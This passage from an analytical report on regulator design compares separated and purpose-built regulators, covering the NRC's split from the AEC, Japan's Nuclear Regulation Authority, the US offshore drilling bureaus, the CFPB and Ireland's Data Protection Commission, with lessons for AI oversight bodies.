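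All 87 regulators in Hanretty and Koop's sample were already outside the ministerial hierarchy, so the results show what extra legal protection adds to a separate agency, not what an office gains by leaving its ministry. A study by Egeberg and Trondal, which Hanretty and Koop cite, addresses the second question more directly. It found that officials in Norwegian agencies paid less attention to political signals than officials in ministries did. Their attention also depended on the political prominence of the subject and how much discretion they had in their work.

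A study of national competition authorities, summarised in LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015), tested whether more independence led to better regulation and found no effect on foreign investment or inflation, although it measured only formal independence. Both outcomes depend on much besides competition policy, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement in enforcement.

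### How long agencies last

Survival is the easiest outcome to observe, and early research overstated it. In the 1970s, Herbert Kaufman compared the US government agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended, which encouraged the belief that agencies are almost immortal. His method missed every agency that was both created and abolished between those dates. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this problem by listing all the agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%.

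An agency counted as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Agencies that only changed their names or moved whole into another organisation did not count. By this rule, neither the American AI testing centre nor its British counterpart has ended, although both have new names and AISI has a new parent department.

Agencies faced a considerably greater risk of termination when their opponents controlled Congress or the White House. In 1995, for example, a new Republican majority in Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions.

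Lewis's 2004 study used nearly the same data to estimate the expected lifespan of agencies with different protections. Half of the agencies, counting those still running in 1997, had a recorded lifespan of ten years or less. The table gives Lewis's estimates as multiples of an agency's typical lifespan, with other characteristics held constant.

| Characteristic | Typical lifespan multiplied by about |
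|---|---|
| Congress created it by statute | 1.6 |
| Its leaders serve fixed terms | 1.5 |
| Law requires party balance among its leaders | 3.2 |
| Its budget request bypasses normal White House review | 4.1 |
| It regulates | 2.6 |
| A board or commission runs it | 0.5 |

The figure for fixed terms is the least certain. Agencies that Congress had excluded from presidential reorganisation survived better than any of these, but only one such agency had ended, so Lewis advised caution about the size of that effect.

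The last row suggests that a multi-member commission does not by itself protect an agency. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would still have a typical lifespan about a quarter shorter than an agency with neither feature. It would last longer than that agency only if the law also required party balance, which would make its typical lifespan about 2.5 times as long.

Regulatory agencies were more likely to survive than other agencies, whatever their structure. Lewis estimated that a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Being part of a ministry may also help. Lewis cites earlier work by Meier, who found that regulators in cabinet departments had a more favourable environment than independent commissions. However, an ineffective regulator may survive because it annoys nobody, so survival doesn't prove good performance.

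In Britain, where a government can usually pass its own laws, James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These are bodies inside departments with their own chief executives and performance targets. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than others. AISI has no separate legal existence and receives much of the press coverage of British AI policy, so its staff should worry more about this pattern than the American one.

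### Reforms that follow disasters

All these results are harder to interpret because governments do not assign structures to regulators at random. They often create a separate regulator after a disaster, when public attention is high and money and new laws are easier to obtain. Comparing the regulator's record before and after the change mixes the effect of separation with the effects of everything else that changed.

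Suppose a ministry's inspectors oversee an industry that ordinarily has 10 serious accidents a year. One year it has 16, and parliament moves the inspectors into a separate regulator, doubles their budget and passes a stricter safety law. A few years later, the industry has 6 accidents a year, so the new regulator appears to have prevented 10 a year.

Six of those 10 accidents would have been avoided anyway, because 16 was unusually high and the industry was likely to return to 10 accidents a year. If the extra inspectors prevented another 2 and the stricter law prevented 1, separation itself prevented 1, so the simple comparison overstates its effect tenfold.

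A better comparison would use a neighbouring country with the same industry and bad year. If that country also doubled the budget and passed the law but left the inspectors in the ministry, its accidents would fall from 16 to 7. The effect of separation is the difference between 7 and 6, or one accident. Such comparisons are rare because a government that finds the money and passes the law usually reorganises the regulator too.

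Accident counts can also make separation look worse than it is. A new regulator that investigates more thoroughly may record accidents that the ministry overlooked. Governments may also give separate regulators to the most dangerous industries, which would have more accidents under any arrangement.

Carrigan's study avoids part of the problem because its grades end in 2008, before the reorganisations that followed the financial crisis and the Gulf spill. Carrigan also reasoned that if politicians had already been splitting up the worst multiple-purpose regulators, those left in the data would be the better performers, and the true penalty for combining jobs would be larger than 9 points. But politicians may give several jobs to agencies in fields where success is difficult, and controls for budget, politics and department do not rule that out. Carrigan could not follow agencies through a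 change of structure, because the budget office regraded only some programmes each year.

Hanretty and Koop allowed for differences between countries, but they could not separate the effect of a law from a government's reasons for passing it. A government that intends to leave its regulator alone may write strong protections into the statute, which would make the law look more effective than it is. But a government that nobody trusts may do the same to reassure investors and then ignore the protections, which would make the law look useless. The second possibility might help explain why the simple correlation was so close to zero.

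Lewis also measured the politics at the time of each agency's creation, including whether different parties held Congress and the presidency, how far apart their views were and how secure the majority was. Accounting for these factors did not change the conclusion that insulated agencies last longer. The survival findings are therefore the most robust of the American results, but they are the least informative about whether a regulator does its job well.

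The British study comes closest to a fair before-and-after comparison of performance. Missing targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed, so any improvement by its replacement would probably not have been just a rebound from a bad year. James and colleagues found that the replacements performed no better than the agencies they succeeded. But most executive agencies provide services and few have to confront powerful companies, so separation might still matter more for a regulator.

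## What changed when safety regulation was split from the body that promoted the industry?

Several governments have tried to end conflicting mandates by moving safety regulators out of the organisation that promoted their industry. Japan did this for nuclear power and the United States for offshore drilling, both after disasters, so new money and new rules arrived along with the new structure. The American nuclear regulator is a better test of separation because Congress separated it in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and kept it separate afterwards. Comparing its first four years with the years after 1979 shows what the disaster added to the effects of separation.

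### American nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, developed reactors and encouraged utilities to buy them. It also licensed those reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The AEC partly separated these jobs long before Congress split them. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved them from its headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda. But its regulatory and promotional staff still answered to the same five commissioners, who wanted nuclear power to succeed.

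The official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, gives an example of how this shared leadership affected safety decisions. By 1971, small-scale tests had cast doubt on emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's fuel with water if the normal coolant escapes. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to back a new type of reactor. The AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and the congressional committee that oversaw it. The regulatory staff took the tests seriously, but the commissioners rushed out interim rules to settle the matter before it delayed licences. The AEC then had to hold 135 days of public hearings, at which its own experts disagreed about the rules.

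The AEC also refused to regulate the warm water that plants discharged into rivers. It had a sound legal argument that the 1954 act covered only radiation, and the courts accepted it. But the AEC also opposed bills that would have given it the authority to regulate these discharges, unless they covered fossil fuel plants too, because it feared the cost of cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a disadvantage.

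The split followed years of growing public distrust of the AEC rather than an accident, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 made reorganisation urgent. Nixon wanted a new agency that could license reactors faster. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) also cited growing criticism that the AEC's regulation of the industry conflicted with its development of new technology. Some supporters therefore hoped the split would produce a stricter regulator, while others wanted a faster one.

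The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is one of the clearest examples of a regulator split off from an existing agency. It opened on January 19, 1975, with about 1,970 former regulatory employees of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Another 6,320 employees went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the development work. The senators modeled the new regulator on the AEC's Regulatory Division and kept a chairman and four other commissioners. The first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner.

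The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing, inspection and enforcement powers. Congress added a duty to report significant safety events every quarter, and fines for company officers who deliberately failed to report violations or dangerous defects. The largest change was that the final say on regulatory questions went to NRC commissioners, who had no reactor programme of their own to protect.

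The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Annual Report 1975* records an increase in inspections around the time of the split. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for more than half of fiscal 1975. The 1976 figures must be partly projections, since the report covers only the period to December 1975.

| Type of inspection | Fiscal 1974 (AEC) | Fiscal 1975 (AEC, then NRC) | Fiscal 1976 (NRC, partly projected) |
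|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 1,363 | 1,960 | 2,065 |
| Fuel facilities | 115 | 148 | 190 |
| Users of radioactive materials | 1,466 | 1,439 | 1,610 |
| Protection against theft and sabotage | 100 | 401 | 515 |
| Incident investigations | 26 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 3,070 | 4,003 | 4,440 |

Total inspections rose by 30% in fiscal 1975 and by a projected 11% in the NRC's first full year. Reactor inspections and checks against theft and sabotage accounted for 898 of the 933 extra inspections in 1975. Before it was abolished, the AEC had tightened nuclear security in response to terrorist attacks in the early 1970s, and the NRC continued that work. The number of reactors was also growing. Separation may have helped, but these figures give little reason to think it caused the increase.

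Fines remained small. The NRC imposed nine in the first half of 1975, totalling $46,750, and one company was still contesting its fine at the end of the year. Only four went to electricity companies, three of them for lapses in plant security. The largest was $12,000, for failures in quality assurance at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The NRC did begin an intensive retraining programme for reactor inspectors and tried stationing some of them at plants for extended periods.

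On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant poured out of a reactor. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling water to a trickle. About half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate.

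The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* severely criticized the four-year-old Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One serving NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The investigators found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected overall safety. In 1975 it considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but industry opposition delayed the requirement. The lack of suitable instruments added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

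Inspection was also poor. Shortly before the accident, the plant's principal inspector inspected it by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector had spent about five months in 1978 trying to interest superiors in an incident at an Ohio plant, where operators had also cut off emergency cooling water. The inspector eventually went directly to two commissioners, who took the warning seriously, but they met a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

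Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), had already found similar faults. It reported in 1978 that NRC inspectors did little independent testing of construction work and relied heavily on the utilities' own evaluations. In early 1979 it concluded that the NRC was not making effective use of its power to impose fines. The NRC sometimes counted a continuing violation as a single one, or reduced a penalty to spare a company financial hardship. After the accident, the NRC proposed to fine the plant's operator $155,000. This was the legal maximum, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, and separating the regulator from the industry's promoter had not raised it.

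The Kemeny Commission attributed some of these failures to an "old promotional philosophy" that the NRC had inherited from the AEC. This supports the prediction that transferred staff will bring their habits with them. But the investigators also blamed problems that a regulator with no history of promotion could have had. Commissioners were unsure of their role, offices did not share information, and staff were spread across several sites. Companies seeking a licence only had to analyse accidents in which a single component failed, but several things went wrong at Three Mile Island.

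The investigators recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the NRC, who would bring in new staff. Carter instead kept the commission and strengthened its chairman. Without changing its basic structure, the NRC then stationed at least two inspectors at each plant site, set stricter requirements for training and testing operators, and created an office to study reports from operating plants. It also suspended new operating licences until February 1980. The NRC has lasted, too. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the AEC's break-up, ends in the early 1980s, when the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it.

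### Japanese nuclear power

Before 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, one of two Cabinet Office bodies that dealt with nuclear policy, oversaw the agency. According to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*, observers thought that the agency's place inside METI left it without enough independence. Neither the agency nor the commission prevented the 2011 Fukushima accident.

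On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant and caused a nuclear disaster. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*, Japan's previous nuclear safety agency had failed to get the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to build a higher seawall. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (Katsuta and Suzuki, 2020) named the failure of the regulatory system as one of the main causes of the accident.

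The government's first plan, published in English by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, was to move the nuclear safety staff out of METI and combine them with related teams from other ministries. The new agency would sit under the Environment Ministry, with 500 staff and a budget of 50 billion yen. In June 2012 Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission. Parliament stated in the founding act (translated by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012) that the accident had revealed the harm done by "vertically-divided administration", meaning ministries that each pursued their own part of nuclear policy.

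The authority opened that September, still mostly staffed by people from the old agency. To weaken their ties to METI, the government adopted a "no-return" rule barring officials from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Sekine reported in the Asahi Shimbun article *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the rule would apply to only seven senior officials on a staff of 485. Other employees who hoped to return to METI would still have had a reason not to antagonize it.

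The authority's technical staff grew in March 2014, when it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government body of engineers. The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014) reported that 384 people joined, bringing the total to about 1,000. The new staff would inspect nuclear facilities and assess their safety and design, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The authority had 17 restart applications waiting. Few of these engineers were new to nuclear safety, since the absorbed body had provided technical support. The merger mainly put them under the same management as the people who made the decisions.

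The authority's enforcement looks very different from its predecessor's. Lawmakers had given it the power to apply new standards to existing reactors, and in 2013 it issued stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, which every reactor had to meet before restarting. It cleared the first two, at the Sendai plant, in 2014, and one restarted in August 2015. Fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. In 2021, after security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the authority barred the company from moving nuclear fuel there, which kept the plant shut. It lifted the order at the end of 2023. In November 2024 it rejected an application for the first time, because Tsuruga 2's operator could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

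A regulator inside METI would have found these decisions harder to make, because METI was responsible for the country's electricity supply and wanted reactors running again. But the authority also had a stronger law and faced a public that no longer trusted the industry. Local governors and courts also delayed some restarts, so the slow pace alone does not measure the authority's strictness.

METI has also regained some influence. In 2023 Parliament moved the limit on how long a reactor may operate from the law the authority administers to one METI administers. The authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe, and its members approved the new safety rules by four votes to one. Separation gave the authority control over safety decisions, but the government could still decide which questions counted as safety and which as energy policy.

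### American offshore drilling

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. The service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them, wrote safety rules and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill.

NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the split to an independent commission that investigated the accident. But the Interior Secretary ordered the split in May 2010, months before the commission reported, and amended the order in June 2010 and August 2011.

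The department first moved revenue collection into a separate office. In 2011 it divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled inspections and enforcement. The staff stayed in the same department under the same secretary, so this was a much weaker separation than the one Congress imposed on the AEC. Congress also did not write the new bureaus into law.

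In 2011 GAO added the department's management of federal oil and gas to its list of government programmes at high risk of failure, partly because of staffing problems. In 2014 it reported that the department struggled to hire and keep petroleum engineers and inspectors because oil companies paid much more and government hiring was slow. Hiring generally took more than 120 days, against a federal target of 80. Reorganisation could not have solved the pay problem, which Congress had addressed by allowing the department to pay some specialists up to 25% more than the normal rate.

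GAO's 2016 report on the safety bureau came closest to judging the split itself. It found that restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the bureau investigated accidents, checked compliance with environmental rules and enforced the law. Old ways of working survived the split, as they had at the NRC. More than four years after the bureau opened, staff still relied on procedures that dated from before the spill.

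The Interior Department did strengthen its rules after 2010, including those on blowout preventers, the heavy valves that seal a well in an emergency. In the department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Secretary Doug Burgum reported about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025. That is roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures the department oversees. The figure measures effort, though, and may include inspections in which the inspector only read a company's records.

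Burgum's order, signed on July 10, 2026, ended the division between leasing and safety by merging the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration, whose director now oversees leasing, inspections and enforcement. The revenue office remains separate. The order requires the new director to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement and to report within a year on measures to improve inspections.

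Burgum argued that the two bureaus had duplicated their leadership, administration and computer systems. The Interior Department's web page *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* adds that the merger will improve coordination. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), the energy lawyer Jim Noe said that people had discussed reunification ever since the split and that oil industry pressure was not behind it. Carrigan's earlier finding that leasing and inspection staff needed each other's information gives Noe's view some support.

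Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger undoes a central reform (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Burgum's order gives them some grounds for concern, because it justifies the merger partly as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, and the same director will now pursue those priorities and supervise the inspectors. The order also states that reviews attributed the disaster to companies' operational failures, not the structure of the old service. But the presidential commission described the causes as systemic and called for reform of government policy as well as industry practice, including a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term.

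A fixed term would have required legislation, which Congress did not pass. Because a secretary had created the bureaus by order, a later secretary could merge them the same way. This fits Lewis's finding that American agencies created by statute last longer. The NRC, by contrast, has stayed independent of the energy department through half a century of changing administrations, although presidents have found other ways to influence it.

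### Did the separate regulator become too strict?

Critics of the NRC now often make the opposite complaint to Kemeny's, that separation replaced a bias towards the industry with a bias against it. They argue that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity a new reactor would provide, so its staff have an incentive to ask for another study. Delays raise a project's interest costs, and power companies may turn to coal or gas, which also harm people.

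President Trump made this case in a May 2025 executive order, which said that the United States had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, while only two of those the NRC had authorised since then had entered commercial operation. He told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. A year earlier, Congress had ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. Neither step gave the NRC a duty to promote the industry, but both pushed it to consider the drawbacks of refusing applications.

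The critics are right about the incentives, and the Kemeny Commission offers some indirect support. It thought the NRC's vast body of regulations encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance instead of thinking about safety. It also described an inspection manual so long that many inspectors did not understand what they were supposed to do.

The numbers in the executive order are weaker evidence. Utilities stopped ordering new plants after 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and cancelled many they had already ordered. Electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. The NRC could not license plants that utilities did not want to build, and it approved most of the plants that companies finished. According to its own history, it issued full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

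Utilities may have stopped ordering reactors partly because they expected long reviews and costly changes during construction, and a count of licences leaves out applications that the regulator discouraged. Estimating that effect would require a comparison with a country that had similar costs and demand but a regulator inside an energy ministry. Japan before 2011 is a possible comparison because its utilities kept building reactors, but its government also supported them in many other ways.

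The timing also counts against a simple link between separation and strictness. The NRC was separate in 1979, when Kemeny's investigators found it too lenient, and still separate in 2025, when Trump found it too strict. Much of what changed in between was a response to Three Mile Island. Separation may make a regulator freer to become strict, but the NRC used that freedom only after an accident prompted it to. Advocates of a similar regulator for frontier AI would have to consider the same asymmetry, since the benefits lost by delaying a model are also hard to see.

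### Separation, money, law and attention

The table gives the most plausible main cause of each change. These are judgements, because no country tried the reforms one at a time.

| Change | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor promoters could no longer overrule American safety decisions | Separation | The AEC's commissioners had held both jobs |
| More American nuclear inspections in 1975 | More reactors and fear of terrorism | The AEC ran the programme for more than half of that year |
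| Resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant and stricter operator training | Attention after Three Mile Island | The NRC had done much less during its first four years of independence |
| Japan's power to apply new standards to old reactors | New law | Parliament could have given the old regulator the same power |
| About 60% more staff at Japan's regulator in 2014 | A merger with a technical body | It happened 18 months after the regulator left METI |
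| Japan's refusal to restart Tsuruga 2 | Separation and new law together | The law set the test, and METI could not intervene in the decision |
| Higher pay for American offshore specialists | A decision by Congress on pay | It did not depend on how the department organised its bureaus |
| Stronger American rules on offshore well safety | Attention after Deepwater Horizon | The rules remain in force after the 2026 merger |

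Separation therefore most clearly changed who could overrule a safety decision. It did much less to improve inspectors' skills or increase fines, at least in the first few years. The weakest separation, at the Interior Department, was also the easiest to reverse. The earlier separation inside the AEC had the same limitation. The regulatory staff had their own director and building, but neither helped when their commissioners wanted the cooling tests kept quiet.

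## How have purpose-built regulators performed?

The American nuclear and offshore regulators kept many old habits because they kept most of their old staff. A purpose-built regulator should have less to unlearn, although the liability of newness suggests it will start slowly. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) are single-purpose regulators with long public records. The CFPB won billions of dollars for consumers in its first years, but from 2025 it almost stopped bringing cases. For years, critics accused the DPC of going easy on American technology companies, and it later imposed some of the largest privacy fines in the world.

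### How Congress built the CFPB

Before 2011, seven federal agencies shared the work of protecting Americans who borrowed money or held bank accounts. Most of them also had to keep banks solvent, and the two duties could conflict because misleading fees can improve a bank's finances. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 transferred many of these agencies' consumer powers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). It also gave the CFPB new authority to enforce consumer law, handle complaints and watch markets for risks. The older regulators still examined banks with assets of $10 billion or less. The CFPB could inspect payday lenders and other nonbank firms that no federal agency had routinely examined.

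Some of the CFPB's staff also came from the older agencies. By June 30, 2011, three weeks before it took over its powers, the CFPB had offered transfers to 349 of their employees. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, reported that 172 had accepted and that others had yet to reply. Far more people had moved to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from its predecessor. The CFPB also hired its leaders from private companies, nonprofit groups, and government, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (2011).

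Congress let the CFPB set its own pay scale, and the bureau began using that power in February 2011. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put CFPB pay around the median for financial regulators and well above the general federal scale. The higher pay made it easier to recruit people whom banks and technology firms also wanted. In a progress report published just before it opened, the CFPB (2011) listed data analysis and "innovative use of technology" among its methods. It soon started a fellowship for designers and programmers. Under Rohit Chopra, director from 2021 to 2025, it had a chief technologist and put technologists on teams with the lawyers and examiners who investigated companies.

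The CFPB's funding was more unusual than its pay. Congress does not vote on its budget each year. The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve transfers that amount, up to a cap. In fiscal 2013 the cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses for 2009, which were $4.98 billion:

0.12 × $4.98 billion ≈ $598 million

The cap then rose with labour costs and reached $823 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025). The CFPB always asked for less than the cap. Its requests grew from $161 million in fiscal 2011 to $729 million in fiscal 2024, but fluctuated as directors changed. Industry groups argued that this funding arrangement was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in 2024.

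### Early enforcement

In its first enforcement action, announced in July 2012, a year after it opened, the CFPB ordered Capital One to refund $140 million to two million credit card customers. The bank's call centres had misled or pressed them into buying extras such as payment protection. The bank also paid a $25 million penalty. Similar orders against Discover and American Express that autumn brought total refunds to about $425 million for nearly six million people.

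This was a quick start for a new agency, but the CFPB took all three actions alongside older banking regulators, which had begun the Discover and American Express investigations. Republican senators also slowed the CFPB by refusing to confirm any director unless Congress replaced the post with a commission, because some of the agency's powers over non-banks depended on having a director. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray without a Senate vote in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him only in July 2013.

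By its fifth anniversary, in July 2016, the CFPB counted $11.7 billion in relief for more than 27 million consumers. Much of this was reduced or cancelled debt rather than cash, and some of the debtors might never have paid. The total also leaves out the value of rules that prevented abuses. It is still large compared with the CFPB's spending, which was less than $600 million a year then. Before 2011, the older agencies had many of the same powers, but consumer protection was not their main job, so the CFPB's single mandate probably explains part of the difference in results. The financial crisis had also left plenty of misconduct to find.

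### The contraction from 2025

Dodd-Frank allowed a president to dismiss the CFPB's director only for serious failings such as neglect of duty. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection, ruling that the president must be able to remove the single head of such an agency at will. Acting director Mick Mulvaney had already used the funding rule against the bureau during President Trump's first term. In January 2018 he asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter and ran the CFPB on its reserves.

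In February 2025 Trump put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge of the CFPB. Vought told staff to stop work and again asked for no new money. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026, found that the CFPB had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. After adopting new priorities it started one case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past. One dropped case, only weeks old, accused Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest.

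The CFPB's new leaders defended the cuts. Mark Paoletta, its chief legal officer, told GAO that the bureau had used its powers to punish companies it disliked, such as payday lenders, without showing harm to consumers. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026) cited a November 2026 report by the CFPB's inspector general, which concluded that the bureau had followed its procedures under Chopra. This finding answers the charge that Chopra broke the rules, but it does not settle whether the cases were worth bringing.

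The administration's first layoff plan covered 88% of CFPB employees, according to GAO's work as reported by Banking Dive (2026). A judge blocked the plan in March 2025, and the appeals court upheld that order in June 2026, after the case had gone back and forth there for over a year (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). By then the CFPB had proposed a smaller plan to cut 67% of its workforce, or 1,152 full-time posts. Both percentages are measured against the staff of about 1,700 in January 2025. Almost 40% of that staff had retired or left voluntarily by July 2026, so the smaller plan would remove roughly half of those who remained. The appeals court sent the smaller plan to the district judge for review, and in July the CFPB and its union agreed to put it on hold until the Senate confirmed a director.

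The funding fight took a similar course. In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on the CFPB's funding from 12% to 6.5%. At the 2025 level, the new cap would have been about $446 million, nearly 40% less than the CFPB had requested for 2024. In November the Justice Department (2025) concluded that the CFPB could not lawfully draw more money, because the law funds it from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" and the Federal Reserve had run at a loss since 2022. A judge rejected this reading on December 30, days before the bureau would probably have run out of money, according to Fortune (2025). Two more judges had reached similar conclusions by September 2026, according to Berry (2026).

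| Protection in the 2010 act | What opponents did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The president needed a reason to dismiss the director | Challenged the rule in the Supreme Court | The president can replace the director at will |
| The Federal Reserve provided the money, without a yearly vote | Asked for none, halved the cap and disputed the legal basis | Judges have kept the money flowing, under a much lower cap |
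| Congress fixed the CFPB's duties by statute | Closed examinations and dropped cases | The CFPB exists but rarely enforces |
| Staff had civil service and union rights | Planned mass layoffs | Courts have held up the layoffs, but almost 40% of staff have left |

The CFPB still exists, as Lewis's survival data would predict for an agency created by statute, but survival has not preserved its ability to regulate. A judge can order managers to keep employees and request money, but can hardly order them to pick good cases and pursue them energetically. The bureau has also lost expertise. According to Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures*, a federal audit found that staff losses had made it harder for the bureau to protect its own computer systems.

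In June 2026 Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the CFPB, as the bureau's permanent director. A Senate committee backed Johnson 13 to 11, with Democrats objecting that the nominee was too close to the industry, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had not voted by early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to confirm Johnson in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson* (2026).

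### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

The DPC began as a much smaller body. A 1988 law created an independent Data Protection Commissioner, whose main job was to handle complaints from people in Ireland. The commissioner could not fine companies and had to try to settle complaints amicably first. In the early 2010s the office had about 30 staff, mostly in Portarlington, a small town outside Dublin.

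The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, greatly expanded the DPC's role. A company that operates across the EU now answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main European base. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so the DPC became lead regulator for services with hundreds of millions of users. It also gained the power to fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Its resources grew quickly, but from a very low base.

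| Year | Annual budget | Staff at end of year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | €1.7 million | About 30 |
| 2018 | €11.7 million | 110 |
| 2020 | €16.9 million | 145 |
| 2025 | €29.1 million | 295 |

The 2025 figures come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC's budget that year was about six and a half cents per EU resident. The Irish government sets the budget annually, and the DPC keeps none of its fines.

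Critics said Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that the DPC had produced draft decisions in only four of the 164 major European cases it led. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take Ireland to court for failing to enforce the GDPR. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The Irish commissioner at first declined to investigate, and the DPC's final decision came ten years after the complaint.

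The complaint that the Irish regulator was lenient has better evidence behind it, because other regulators could examine its work. A lead authority must send its draft decision to its counterparts in the other countries concerned. If they object and cannot reach agreement, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, settles the dispute by vote. Of the nine disputes the board had settled by the end of 2023, eight concerned Irish drafts, and the board required changes in all eight. In four of those cases, the two sides were far apart.

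| Case | Fine in the DPC's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (2023) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

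In the Facebook case, the DPC and the board disagreed about the law as well as the size of the fine. Facebook had written personalised advertising into its terms of service and argued that its contract with users allowed it to process their data for this. The DPC accepted the argument and proposed a fine only because Facebook had explained it badly. The board ruled that the processing had no legal basis. In the transfers case, the DPC thought an order to stop the transfers was enough and a fine would be disproportionate. The WhatsApp, Facebook and Meta increases add up to at least €1.5 billion, more than a third of the €4.04 billion in fines that the DPC issued from 2018 to the end of 2025.

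The count of eight out of nine makes the DPC look a little worse than it was, because it led most of the cases against the largest companies, which were the most likely to cause a dispute. But the board's corrections were nearly always toward stricter enforcement. In October 2023, at Norway's request, the board ordered the DPC to ban Meta's advertising practices across Europe within two weeks. The DPC sued the board over its orders to investigate Meta further, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025.

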